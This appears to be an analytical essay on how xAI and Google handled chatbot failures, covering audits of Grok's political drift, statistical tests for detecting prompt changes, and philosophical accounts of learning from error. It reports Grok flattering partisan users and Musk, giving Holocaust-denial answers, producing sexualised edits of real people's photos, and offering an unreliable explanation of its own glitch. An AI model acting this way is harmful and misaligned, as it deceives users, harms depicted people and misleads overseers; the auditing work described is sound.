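By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. Accounts differ on social questions, such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on these, which could mean that the answers had not moved. FlowingData, apparently in the newspaper's own words, reports that about a third of all the answers "had moved to the left". heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also says the social answers became more left-wing,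 so a leftward shift on these questions is better supported.

xAI's edits had no effect on the social answers if those answers merely stayed on the left, but if they moved left, the edits had the opposite of the effect Musk wanted on about a third of the questions. One possible reason is that a prompt encouraging bluntness makes the leanings a model acquired in training show more plainly in its answers, and those leanings may be conservative on taxes and liberal on abortion. This explanation is a guess that the replay doesn't test.

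The drift was also uneven. According to heise, the first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers significantly to the left, and this was undone days later. The timing fits the commits, since xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July and restored a similar one on 12 July. In one of the newspaper's more striking examples, Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and by 11 July it said there were only two. If the earlier answer came from the version that had temporarily moved left, the contrast exaggerates the longer-term change.

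A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so some answers would have changed even if the edits had no effect. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured this variation in other chatbots by having five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice in a row, every day for 30 days. A configuration's two scores for the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average.

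If "more than half" of the 41 answers was 21 and "about a third" was 14, only six answers stayed where they were, so the count must have included small movements. Tossing a coin for each of the other 35 would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 about 31 percent of the time, so the totals alone would be weak evidence of a shift to the right. But the true number may have been well above 21. The pattern by subject is more convincing, because economic and social answers are unlikely to move in opposite directions by chance.

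The reporters also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without the public chatbot's political instructions. The Decoder says this "Unprompted Grok" gave much more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's or Gemini's, and concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison is good evidence that the prompt contributed a great deal to the slant. It is less clear what "neutral" means here, because ChatGPT's and Gemini's models score left of center on standard political questionnaires.

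### What a replay can miss

That lean partly depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave political questionnaires to six models, not including Grok. On 500 questions that divide American voters, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the questioner opened with "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Introducing the questioner as a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect, raising the share to between 85 and 93 percent.

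Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe the likely questioner when the prompt did not identify one. In 94 percent of replies, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic. On a smaller set of questions, the models answered 75 percent of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer.

The newspaper's comparison between prompts can still be valid despite this problem, since the apparent questioner was presumably the same throughout. But the results may not apply to X, where Grok replies to people whose politics are often obvious from their posts. An edit could leave the answers to an anonymous survey unchanged while making Grok much more agreeable to one group of users.

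A replay also covers only the text the tester has, so replaying the published prompt for the week of 8 July would have left out the old instructions that xAI blamed. The questions were unlike the hostile threads in which Grok praised Hitler.

Finally, reproducing how Grok answered in May requires the May model as well as the May prompt. If the weights have changed since then, running the old prompt shows only what it does to today's model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how models from five providers chose startups to invest in, changing only the founder's name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four fifths of its original size.

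### A test for any change

Counting which answers moved left or right requires someone to decide what left and right mean for each question. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, use a statistical test that avoids this decision. They adapted it from Prompt Detective, a method by Levin and colleagues for finding out whether a service is using a particular system prompt. It needs only the chatbot's answers and works as follows:

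1. Ask a fixed set of questions several times each, and save the answers. Do the same again later.
2. Use a separate language model to turn every answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. Average the vectors from each period and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. For each question, mix the earlier and later answers together and divide them at random into two new groups of the original size. Recalculate the averages and their similarity. Repeat this many times.
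5. Find the share of these shuffles in which the two groups were at least as dissimilar as the real ones. That share is the p-value.

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way. For vectors *a* and *b*, it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.8. Real answer vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

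Suppose an auditor asks five questions ten times each, both before and after an edit. The average of the 50 earlier answers and the average of the 50 later ones have a similarity of 0.96. Two batches from an unchanged chatbot would also differ slightly, so the auditor shuffles the answers between the two batches 1,000 times. Only 3 shuffles give a similarity of 0.96 or lower, so the p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.003. Kröger and Barkett report a change when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result counts as one. If 400 shuffles had given a similarity that low, the p-value would have been 0.4, and ordinary variation could have explained the difference.

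Shuffling within each question matters because, if the auditor mixed all the answers together, one random group might get more answers about prayer in schools and the other more about pandemics. The groups would then differ because of their subjects, which could hide a real change in how the chatbot answered.

The p-value of 0.003 means that if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3 times in 1,000. It is not the probability that nothing changed.

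### Eighteen false alarms a year

At a threshold of 0.05, each test of an unchanged chatbot has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. That may be reasonable for a single comparison before a release. But an auditor who ran the test every day on an unchanged chatbot would expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). Testing five subjects separately each day would raise that to about 91. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge the problem but simulate only one comparison at a time.

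The simplest solution is to lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 divided by 365, or about 0.00014, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5 percent. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001, so the auditor would need at least 7,300 shuffles a day to measure values that small. The extra shuffles take little compute because they reuse the same answers. The bigger drawback is that a stricter threshold misses more small changes.

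*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead combines evidence over time using e-values. An e-value is a score whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. When an auditor properly combines these scores into a running total that starts at 1, the chance of it ever reaching 20 if nothing has changed is at most one in 20, however often the auditor checks. This suits continuous monitoring better than a daily test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time.

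Frequent monitoring can be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 publicly available model services over more than four months. Each check requested a single token, which is a word or part of one, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. The researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. One provider told them it made changes regularly but would not share details. Tracking these probabilities is a sensitive way to detect a change, but it reveals even less than a full answer would about what users will notice.

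### Thirty-seven out of 37

Kröger and Barkett tested their method by changing system prompts themselves. In one experiment, they added a religious outlook to a short, neutral prompt. In another, they told the model to let belief in a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning that belief. They then asked it general political questions on topics such as education and inequality. Next, they used the long prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4. About a quarter of the comparisons were controls, in which the prompt stayed the same.

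| Change to the prompt | Models | Changes found | False alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Hidden conspiracy belief | The same three | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Conservative Christian edit to Grok's prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The perfect Grok 4 score shows only that the test reliably detects one large edit. Kröger and Barkett wrote a single edited version by hand and compared it with the original 37 times. Their edit added a line about "Judeo-Christian ethics" and changed four others, including one that told Grok to judge media viewpoints against "biblical values". xAI's own commits in July 2025 were sometimes much smaller, changing a single sentence. Kröger and Barkett note that they could not use the May edit about South Africa because xAI never released its text.

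Thirteen controls are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20 percent, 13 controls would produce no false alarms about 5 percent of the time. The three experiments together had 5 false alarms in 196 controls, or 2.6 percent, which is more reassuring.

A bigger weakness is that the controls used identical prompts, while every altered prompt differed from its partner in wording as well as ideology. Levin and colleagues had found that even typing errors in a system prompt can cause a detectable shift, so the test may have been responding partly to the extra words, regardless of their meaning. A better control would have added a harmless sentence of the same length, perhaps about formatting dates, to see how often the test detected a change. Without that control, the results show that the method detects edits, but not that it can distinguish a political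 edit from a harmless one.

The test doesn't identify the cause of a change in a live service either. For example, Vasilyev's daily questions showed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was markedly more neutral than usual on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September 2026. It normally gave a score of zero to at most 2.5 percent of the presidential actions, but on those days the share was 8 percent at one effort setting and 14 percent at another. The shift ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

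### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

The cause is even harder to isolate with a new release, because the company may change the model, its training and its instructions together. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. A scripted user revealed a view on abortion over several messages, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Each release had 50 conversations with each of five kinds of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

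OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, scored it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average score | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.30 |
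| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with users on both sides. Grok 4.3 no longer gave strongly liberal users the answer they seemed to want, but it still did this for strongly conservative users, and it answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had. Timoneda concludes that Grok 4.3 leans significantly more conservative. That is mostly right, although moderately conservative users got less restrictive answers from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3. Some of the averages also rest on very few answers, and the one for strongly conservative users of Grok 3 rests on only two.

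A simpler measurement, averaging all answers with each refusal counted as a neutral 5, would have missed nearly all of this. The overall averages would be 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Both chatbots would look centrist, because most answers were refusals and the rest partly cancelled out.

Timoneda could establish that Grok's behaviour had changed, but not why or whether xAI intended it. An edit to the public chatbot's political instructions probably doesn't explain the change, since Timoneda used the API, where Grok appears to run without them. Different training is more likely, but an outsider can't confirm it. Nobody can now repeat the February half of the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available. Timoneda could make the comparison only by having saved the earlier conversations, which were not part of the study's preregistered plan.

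### What a company could have learned before release

xAI was in a much better position than any of these researchers. It had the complete prompts, including text that other programs added, and could keep the old weights. It could also have run its July ablations before the update instead of after the failure.

If xAI had replayed the 41 questions in early July, it would have seen that its draft prompt moved economic answers to the right and, if the later pattern was already present, social answers to the left. xAI probably could not have predicted "MechaHitler" from the replay, because polite survey questions don't resemble a thread full of antisemitic jokes. To predict that, xAI needed to test the full set of instructions that Grok would receive on a collection of real threads, including hostile ones.

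Google could have run a similar test on its image generator, using a fixed list of requests with and without its rule about variety. The results for "a person walking a dog" would have shown whether the rule worked as intended, and those for a German soldier in 1943 would have shown where it needed an exception.

The permutation test would have been most useful for checking what an edit was not supposed to change. If xAI had run it on ordinary questions before the May edit went live, it would probably have given a very small p-value, without anyone having to read the answers or guess in advance what Grok might start saying. The same applies to the 7 July code update, assuming xAI did not mean it to alter Grok's opinions. A company using a staged rollout could repeat the comparison on the first small group of users.

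Before launching Grok 4.3, xAI could also have run scripted users like Timoneda's on both models, each with the old and new instructions, to separate the causes. If the new model gave conservative users special treatment under both sets of instructions, the model would be the likely source. If this happened only under the new instructions, whichever model was used, the wording would be the likely source.

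### Different is not the same as worse

None of these measurements can show whether a change is an improvement. When xAI removed the old instructions after 8 July, Grok's answers in hostile threads should have changed a lot, so a permutation test would have detected the repair as readily as the fault. As Vasilyev puts it, "Robustness is not correctness," and the test would also have missed a fault that was there from the start. If a chatbot doubts the number of Holocaust victims in every batch of answers, there is no change to detect.

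Judging a change requires a standard, which is fairly easy to choose when the facts are settled. On climate change, Timoneda set the target at 10, which represents the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed no views but only 6.78 with strong sceptics. The lower score is worse by any standard based on evidence.

Grok's answers on political violence are harder to compare because its June claim was about how deadly right-wing violence was, while its answer under the July prompt was about the number of incidents. One side could be responsible for more incidents and the other for more deaths. A scorer who recorded only that the answer had moved right would not have checked whether either claim was true.

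User surveys are another standard. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which large numbers of people judged the slant of models' answers, and suggests that companies could use such judgments to adjust their models. Surveys that large are too expensive to run regularly, so companies might have to use smaller panels. These would measure whether people find an answer slanted, which matters for trust, but people can also find an accurate answer slanted.

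Whether Grok's answers on abortion improved depends on which reasonable standard is used. Timoneda set a neutral range of 4 to 6 in advance, and Grok's average answer to strongly liberal users moved into that range, from 9.24 to 4.41. This is an improvement if the aim is neutrality. But Grok 3 had flattered strong partisans on both sides, while Grok 4.3 flattered only the conservatives, which is worse if the aim is to treat users equally.

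## Whether the corrections lasted

A correction can fail because the bad output returns, or because the weakness that allowed it remains and allows something else. After xAI's repair in May 2025, Grok stopped bringing up South Africa, but the weakness remained. Less than eight weeks later, a code update gave Grok instructions that the review xAI had promised apparently didn't catch.

Most of the earlier fixes concerned written instructions, so only a later failure that also came from written instructions directly tests whether they lasted. Releasing a picture tool without a filter is a different kind of fault, although it may be evidence of how carefully the company checks its products.

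### Google's pictures of people

Google brought back images of people in August 2024, and image generation is now available in every country and language where the Gemini app is, according to *Nano Banana 2.1*, Google's page on its current image model. No errors like the 2024 images of German soldiers seem to have drawn wide coverage since. That is weak evidence that the historical images are now accurate, because there appears to be no public audit that tests each of Google's image models with the same historical and open-ended requests.

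The closest evidence on whether the corrections lasted is a small test from late 2025, which points to a different problem. *Google’s AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised ‘white saviour’ visuals*, published in The Guardian on 4 December, described tens of attempts to prompt Google's newest image generator with "volunteer helps children in Africa". All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. The tool sometimes added the logo of a large charity.

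This is nearly the reverse of the 2024 failure. The request didn't specify the volunteer's race, and Google's rule about variety was meant for such requests, but the results showed the old default that the rule was written to suppress. Two years earlier, NPR (2023) had reported similar pictures from Midjourney, another company's image generator. People familiar with the technology expected them because photographs have long shown suffering people of colour with white Western aid workers.

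Google may have dropped its rule after 2024, or kept it in a form that the new model didn't follow. It may also have added an exception for requests that specify a setting, as Raghavan's explanation implied it should, and "in Africa" may have triggered it. Repeating the same request can't distinguish these explanations, but replacing "in Africa" with "in a park" would help. If the volunteers then varied, the exception would be the more likely explanation.

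Google's correction seems to have lasted in that the false historical pictures did not return. But the bias it had tried to correct was still there, or had come back, almost two years after the pause.

### A launch that lasted a day

Pichai had also promised better launch processes and more red-teaming. In July 2026, Google announced that users of Google Earth, its satellite map, could generate images based on real places, but it withdrew the feature the next day. *Google Earth AI controversy* (Combs, 2026) shows a satellite image to which Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, had added a nonexistent nuclear reactor.

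Google said it had seen screenshots that "appear to violate our policies" and would bring the feature back with stronger guardrails. It added that the images carried a watermark and were not visible to others in the main view. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) notes that the company did not specify the violations or what the new guardrails would block.

A fake nuclear or military site is one of the first things a tester would try with a tool that alters satellite images. Either nobody tried it or Google decided the watermark was protection enough. The second would at least have been a considered judgment, but Google reversed it within a day of public use. Google withdrew the feature much faster than in 2024, when the faulty pictures were available for three weeks, but its testing before launch seems to have improved less.

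### Grok in November 2025

xAI's record is worse on both tests. In November 2025 Grok told a user in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been built for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Six months earlier xAI's chatbot had cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered. The wording was different, but it was recognisably the same kind of answer, and French prosecutors added it to an existing investigation of X.

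Around 20 November, users also found that Grok praised Musk to an absurd degree, for example by rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had deliberately steered Grok into such answers. Some probably had, once the joke spread. But asking which of two men is fitter does little to steer the answer, and a chatbot is flawed if it can be steered so easily into praising its owner.

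The November flattery was the third way Grok had favoured Musk in one year, after the February instruction and Grok 4's searches for his opinions. Its cause is unknown. xAI's July instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs may not have covered it, because Grok's answers praised Musk rather than repeating his opinions.

xAI last changed its public prompt files on 18 November, about two days before the flattery became news. If it corrected the flattery by editing the prompt, it did not publish the edit. Outsiders therefore can't use the published prompts to check whether the instructions had failed again. That check would be the most direct test of the review that xAI promised in May.

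### Edits of real people's photographs

The largest failure came from a new feature in December 2025 that let anyone on X generate images with Grok, or reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to edit it. Many users asked Grok to undress the person or put them in revealing clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that monitors online abuse, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks, including some of minors.

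X imposed two restrictions in January:

- **9 January 2026:** only paying subscribers could generate or edit images through the Grok account.
- **14 January 2026:** new technical measures were meant to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

In July 2025 xAI had switched off Grok's replies about 16 hours after the faulty update. This time it took at least nine days after the feature reached everyone to impose the first restriction. The images were public posts on a network that Musk also owned, so the round-the-clock team xAI had promised in May should have been able to find them easily. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission and the UK's data protection regulator opened investigations.

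In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (November 2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou measured what happened after the restrictions. They first asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a right to apply, but X declined. They then used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, saving about twenty recent conversations on each visit. They collected 2,039,067 conversations, and Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them.

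The pictures were still retrievable for 50,041 conversations. A language model that can read images checked whether the user in each conversation had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations. One person reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

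The sample alone contains about 41 such conversations a day, and they appeared throughout the five weeks. More than half involved making clothes more revealing or replacing them with a sexualised outfit, which the measures of 14 January were supposed to prevent. Swimwear, an obvious target for a filter, accounted for only 5.2 percent. That could mean the filter caught the most obvious requests and missed the rest, but there are no figures from before January for comparison.

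The study's main limitation is its lack of earlier figures. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the restrictions reduced the problem. Their percentage also covers only conversations in which Grok made an image, so it would leave out refusals even if Grok refused nine out of ten sexualised requests.

The true share may be somewhat higher than 3 percent. To check the software, three reviewers labelled 100 conversations that it had flagged and 100 that it had not. It caught about 98 percent of the real cases in this sample, so it missed roughly one among the 100 it had not flagged. If it missed 1 in 100 of the more than 47,000 conversations it did not flag overall, it missed about 470 cases, and the share would be 4 percent. One missed case is too few for a firm estimate, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate.

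About 81 percent of the people targeted appeared to be women. The software classed 22.7 percent as private individuals, but that figure is very rough because a check found the software was right about people's public roles only 52 percent of the time.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for about 310 of them (20.3 percent). Since only subscribers could use the feature by then, these nine were presumably paying customers whose accounts X could identify. Suspending them early would have been an easy way to remove many of the images, but most of the problem would have remained, because 669 users had only one confirmed case each.

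The January correction failed the first test within about five weeks. It may have made the images much rarer, but it did not stop them.

### Instructions or missing safeguards

Missing safeguards are probably most to blame for these images. Whatever the system prompt contains, a company can check a finished picture before posting it and block it if it sexualises a real person. The check needs to include the original photograph and the whole conversation, as Fontana and colleagues recommend, because a request to shorten a dress may look harmless by itself.

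But written instructions may have contributed. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. According to Virginia's complaint, quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Grok's published prompts included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage.

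Such a line has a reasonable purpose. People often call adult women girls, and a chatbot that refused every request containing the word would repeat Gemini's over-caution of 2024. But wording that does little harm in a written story can do much more when the user attaches a photograph of a real teenager. It is also unclear whether the tool that edited the photographs received these lines.

If Virginia is quoting xAI's GitHub repository, anyone could have read the lines before the feature reached all users, because xAI last updated those files in November 2025. Publication would then have worked as intended but made no difference, because nobody who could have stopped the launch acted on the lines.

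### The gibberish of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, users of a version called Grok Lite began receiving strings of unrelated words. One who asked for a PDF got several paragraphs beginning "match it without your and they and two for planets", though the wording varied slightly between news sites. McKay (2026) adds in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* that another user's source links led to websites about reinforcement learning, a training method. The Grok account on X was unaffected, and the technology site TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the fault.

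The explanation for Grok's nonsensical responses came from the Grok account as it answered annoyed users, and xAI did not reply to TechCrunch, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report (2026). The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) nevertheless attributes the explanation, a "rare temporary generation glitch", to the company. As with the Holocaust answers in 2025, the chatbot's account of its own fault is poor evidence.

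No evidence links this failure to written instructions. A bad instruction usually produces fluent sentences with the wrong content, while random words suggest a fault in the model or the software that runs it. The episode is therefore relevant to the earlier corrections only because xAI again left users without a reliable explanation.

The table sets out a rough judgment of where each later failure came from.

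| Failure | Probable source | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Google's "white saviour" pictures, 2025 | Defaults learned in training; any written rule is unknown | The 2024 fix, in part |
| Fake satellite images in Google Earth, 2026 | Missing safeguards | Google's promised launch checks |
| Grok's flattery and Holocaust denial, November 2025 | Unknown | Possibly xAI's review of prompts |
| Sexualised edits of photographs, from December 2025 | Missing image safeguards, perhaps with permissive instructions | xAI's monitoring and pre-release checks |
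| Grok Lite's gibberish, August 2026 | Probably a software or model fault | None of the earlier fixes |

None of these clearly came from a bad edit to the instructions. xAI's three failures of that kind all happened between February and July 2025, which is mildly encouraging about its review process. But the public has not had current prompts since November 2025, so it would be harder to tell whether a bad edit caused a later failure.

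### Allegations in court

Two kinds of lawsuit concern what happened inside xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and has since renamed. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, sued in a California state court in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly complained to supervisors that the company was failing to prioritise safety. He says it fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to its leaders on the subject.

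Kim's account is unusual because it puts little blame on Musk. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says Kim describes Musk as expecting proper safety testing. Kim accuses his supervisor, xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, of flouting Musk's wishes. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters.

If Kim is right, xAI was resisting safety checks two months after its July apology promised new "pre-release processes" and three months before it gave everyone the image editor. That would be strong evidence that xAI had not fixed the weakness in its process. But Kim is seeking damages, and his claims are so far only one side of the dispute.

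New Mexico sued Elon Musk and xAI on 1 December 2026, as Willis (2026) reported that day in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), which draws on the state's announcement, New Mexico alleges that Grok generated dozens of sexualised images of adults and children in the state, and that the defendants launched it without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. The state wants $5,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), whose headline mistakenly says Mexico instead of New Mexico, counts ten other states, including Virginia and Oregon, that had already taken legal action against AI platforms over child safety.

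The announcement does not date those warnings. If testers gave them before December 2025, xAI had checked the feature and ignored the result. If the warnings came only after the launch, the checks were inadequate and xAI was slow to respond.

These reports include no reply by xAI to New Mexico. A week earlier, the company answered the Virginia and Oregon suits by calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and saying it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also said it acts against the accounts of people who try to get around its safeguards and notifies the police. Musk had likewise pointed to users' prompts in July and November 2025. Users did ask for these images, but after blaming users twice before, xAI should expect them to misuse its next feature too.

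Virginia disputes that the tightening worked. It alleges that X misled the public in January about the new limits, because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Fontana and colleagues did not study the app or the website. They found that the limits did not always hold on X itself, which supports Virginia's broader point that the safeguards were weak, but not its allegation that X misled the public.

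### What the public record misses

Public incidents are an incomplete and biased count of failures. Anyone can see Grok's replies on X, while only the user sees most of what Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok's own app produce. Comparing headlines therefore makes Grok look worse than its rivals even if their error rates are the same. Grok probably does have more serious failures, but headlines can't show how many more.

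Incident lists have the same problem, since they often depend on the press. OECD's *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that uses software to classify news articles. The entry lists Kim's lawsuit as an incident because the article about it also mentioned offensive and explicit content from Grok. Anyone who added up such entries could count the same images several times, once for the scandal and again for each lawsuit.

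Failures that look like ordinary answers are the most likely to be missing from the record, because they are harder to notice than random words or images of undressed strangers. The February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump became known because users could read it, not because its effects stood out.

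## What counts as learning by experiment

Google's false historical pictures did not come back, and Grok stopped bringing up South Africa. These facts don't show that either company learned by experiment, because people can stumble on a fix without finding out why it works. We can check the four episodes against some conditions for learning from a mistake, drawn from the work of the philosophers John Dewey and Karl Popper and the organisational theorist Chris Argyris.

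### Value judgments as predictions

Dewey (1859–1952) was a leading American pragmatist. Pragmatists judge ideas largely by what happens when people act on them, and Dewey applied this standard to ethics as well as science.

Many chatbot instructions, such as to vary the people in pictures or to distrust the press, express value judgments. Dewey thought experiments could count for or against such judgments, even though the instructions aren't simply true or false. As Elizabeth Anderson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he held that a value judgment includes a prediction that if someone acts in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and people will value them. He thought acting on the judgment shows whether the prediction was right.

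Inquiry starts when a habit runs into trouble. Anderson's example is a person who eats ice cream without thinking about it and keeps getting stomach aches. The person works out that ice cream is the cause and imagines what would happen if they gave it up, took pills or bought a lactose-free kind. They choose the lactose-free kind, and if it tastes bad or the aches continue, they think again.

Google's rule about variety can also be stated as a prediction that users around the world will prefer Gemini's pictures if it varies the people in them whenever a user doesn't specify ethnicity. The pictures of German soldiers were evidence against that prediction, but not against a narrower one about dog walkers and football players.

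A failure can also show that someone misunderstood the problem. When a treatment doesn't work, a doctor may reconsider the diagnosis as well as the drug. A failure can even lead someone to change their aim. In another of Anderson's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to span it is narrow and her balance is bad, so she decides that the lake isn't worth the risk. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an aim as settled before finding out what reaching it would involve.

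Critics object that this has to stop somewhere, since the woman's decision depends on not wanting to be hurt. Dewey accepted that people always hold some values fixed while they deliberate, but replied that they can examine any of those values at another time.

Dewey was therefore a fallibilist: he held that any belief, including a moral one, may be wrong and should stay open to revision. That doesn't mean changing course at every complaint. Anderson distinguishes intelligent judgments, which build on what has worked in similar situations, from "random trial-and-error".

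Dewey drew a related contrast in "Experience and Thinking", a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916). In what he called "cut and try", people do one thing after another until something works, and then keep doing what worked. They learn that an act and a result are connected, but not how. xAI learned at least that much in May 2025, when it restored Grok's earlier prompt and the replies about South Africa stopped. But xAI could not learn from this alone why an instruction on one political topic had affected replies about baseball.

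### Trying something out before doing it

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey described deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" in which a person imagines courses of action to see where they lead. The advantage is that an imagined act can be taken back, whereas "an act overtly tried out is irrevocable, its consequences cannot be blotted out."

The same is true of an edit to a live system prompt, since restoring the old text doesn't undo what people have already read.

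Software also allows a middle option that Dewey's contrast leaves out. A company can run an edited chatbot on saved conversations without showing anyone the answers. This is a real trial, because the model may do something nobody had imagined, but the company can throw the answers away. Running such a trial, rather than only imagining the result, matters for system prompts because their effects are so hard to imagine. xAI therefore had a better option than thinking harder or finding out in public.

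Dewey did not want people to rehearse forever, and he warned of "vices of reflection" such as becoming afraid to decide anything. A company that released nothing until it was certain would learn very little about how people use its product.

### Popper's defence of trial and error

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that trial and error was the only way to learn about society. In a lecture written in 1940, which the blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, he criticised politicians who want to rebuild society from a single blueprint. He preferred "piecemeal" reform, which tackles the most urgent evils by changing one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises his view of scientific method in similar terms, as "a refined and institutionalized process of trial and error".

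Any criticism of xAI's trial and error therefore has to be about how the company tried things or what it did with the errors, since using trial and error is not a fault in itself.

Popper set some requirements for learning by experiment in his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. A passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, describes a reformer who compares "the results expected with the results achieved", watches for unwanted side effects, and avoids changes so complex that nobody could tell which cause had which effect. xAI did poorly on the last of these in July 2025, when within about a week it loosened Grok's published instructions, accidentally restored old ones, removed both and launched a new model.

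Popper used "small scale" to mean changing one institution at a time, however many people it affects. He counted a new tax as a small experiment even though it affects a whole country, so a one-sentence edit that reaches every Grok user would presumably qualify too. But he favoured small changes partly because they do limited damage when they go wrong, and an edit's length is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. In May, a single change to the prompt affected Grok's replies on almost every subject.

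Popper also hoped politicians would start to "look out for their own mistakes" and stop making excuses for them. Raghavan partly did this when he described two separate faults in Gemini, but Babuschkin did not when he said in February that xAI's system was "working as it should".

Popper's approach seems better suited to judging means than ends. In the doctoral thesis *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, Cornelissen (2014) argues that Popper separated facts from decisions so strictly that his method can't explain how a choice of ends could be rational. If xAI had wanted Grok to protect Musk's reputation, it could have tried one instruction at a time, measured the results and kept whatever worked best. That would be careful piecemeal engineering for a bad aim. Dewey's account handles this problem better because it lets the results count against the aim.

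### Correcting the action or the aim

Argyris (1982) wrote in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* that organisations make the same distinction harder to act on. He wrote that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors, and that it also has to know when it cannot.

His example was a thermostat set to 68°F, which turns the heating on and off to keep the room at that temperature. This is single-loop learning, because it corrects an error without reconsidering the setting. Double-loop learning would also include checking whether 68°F was the right temperature.

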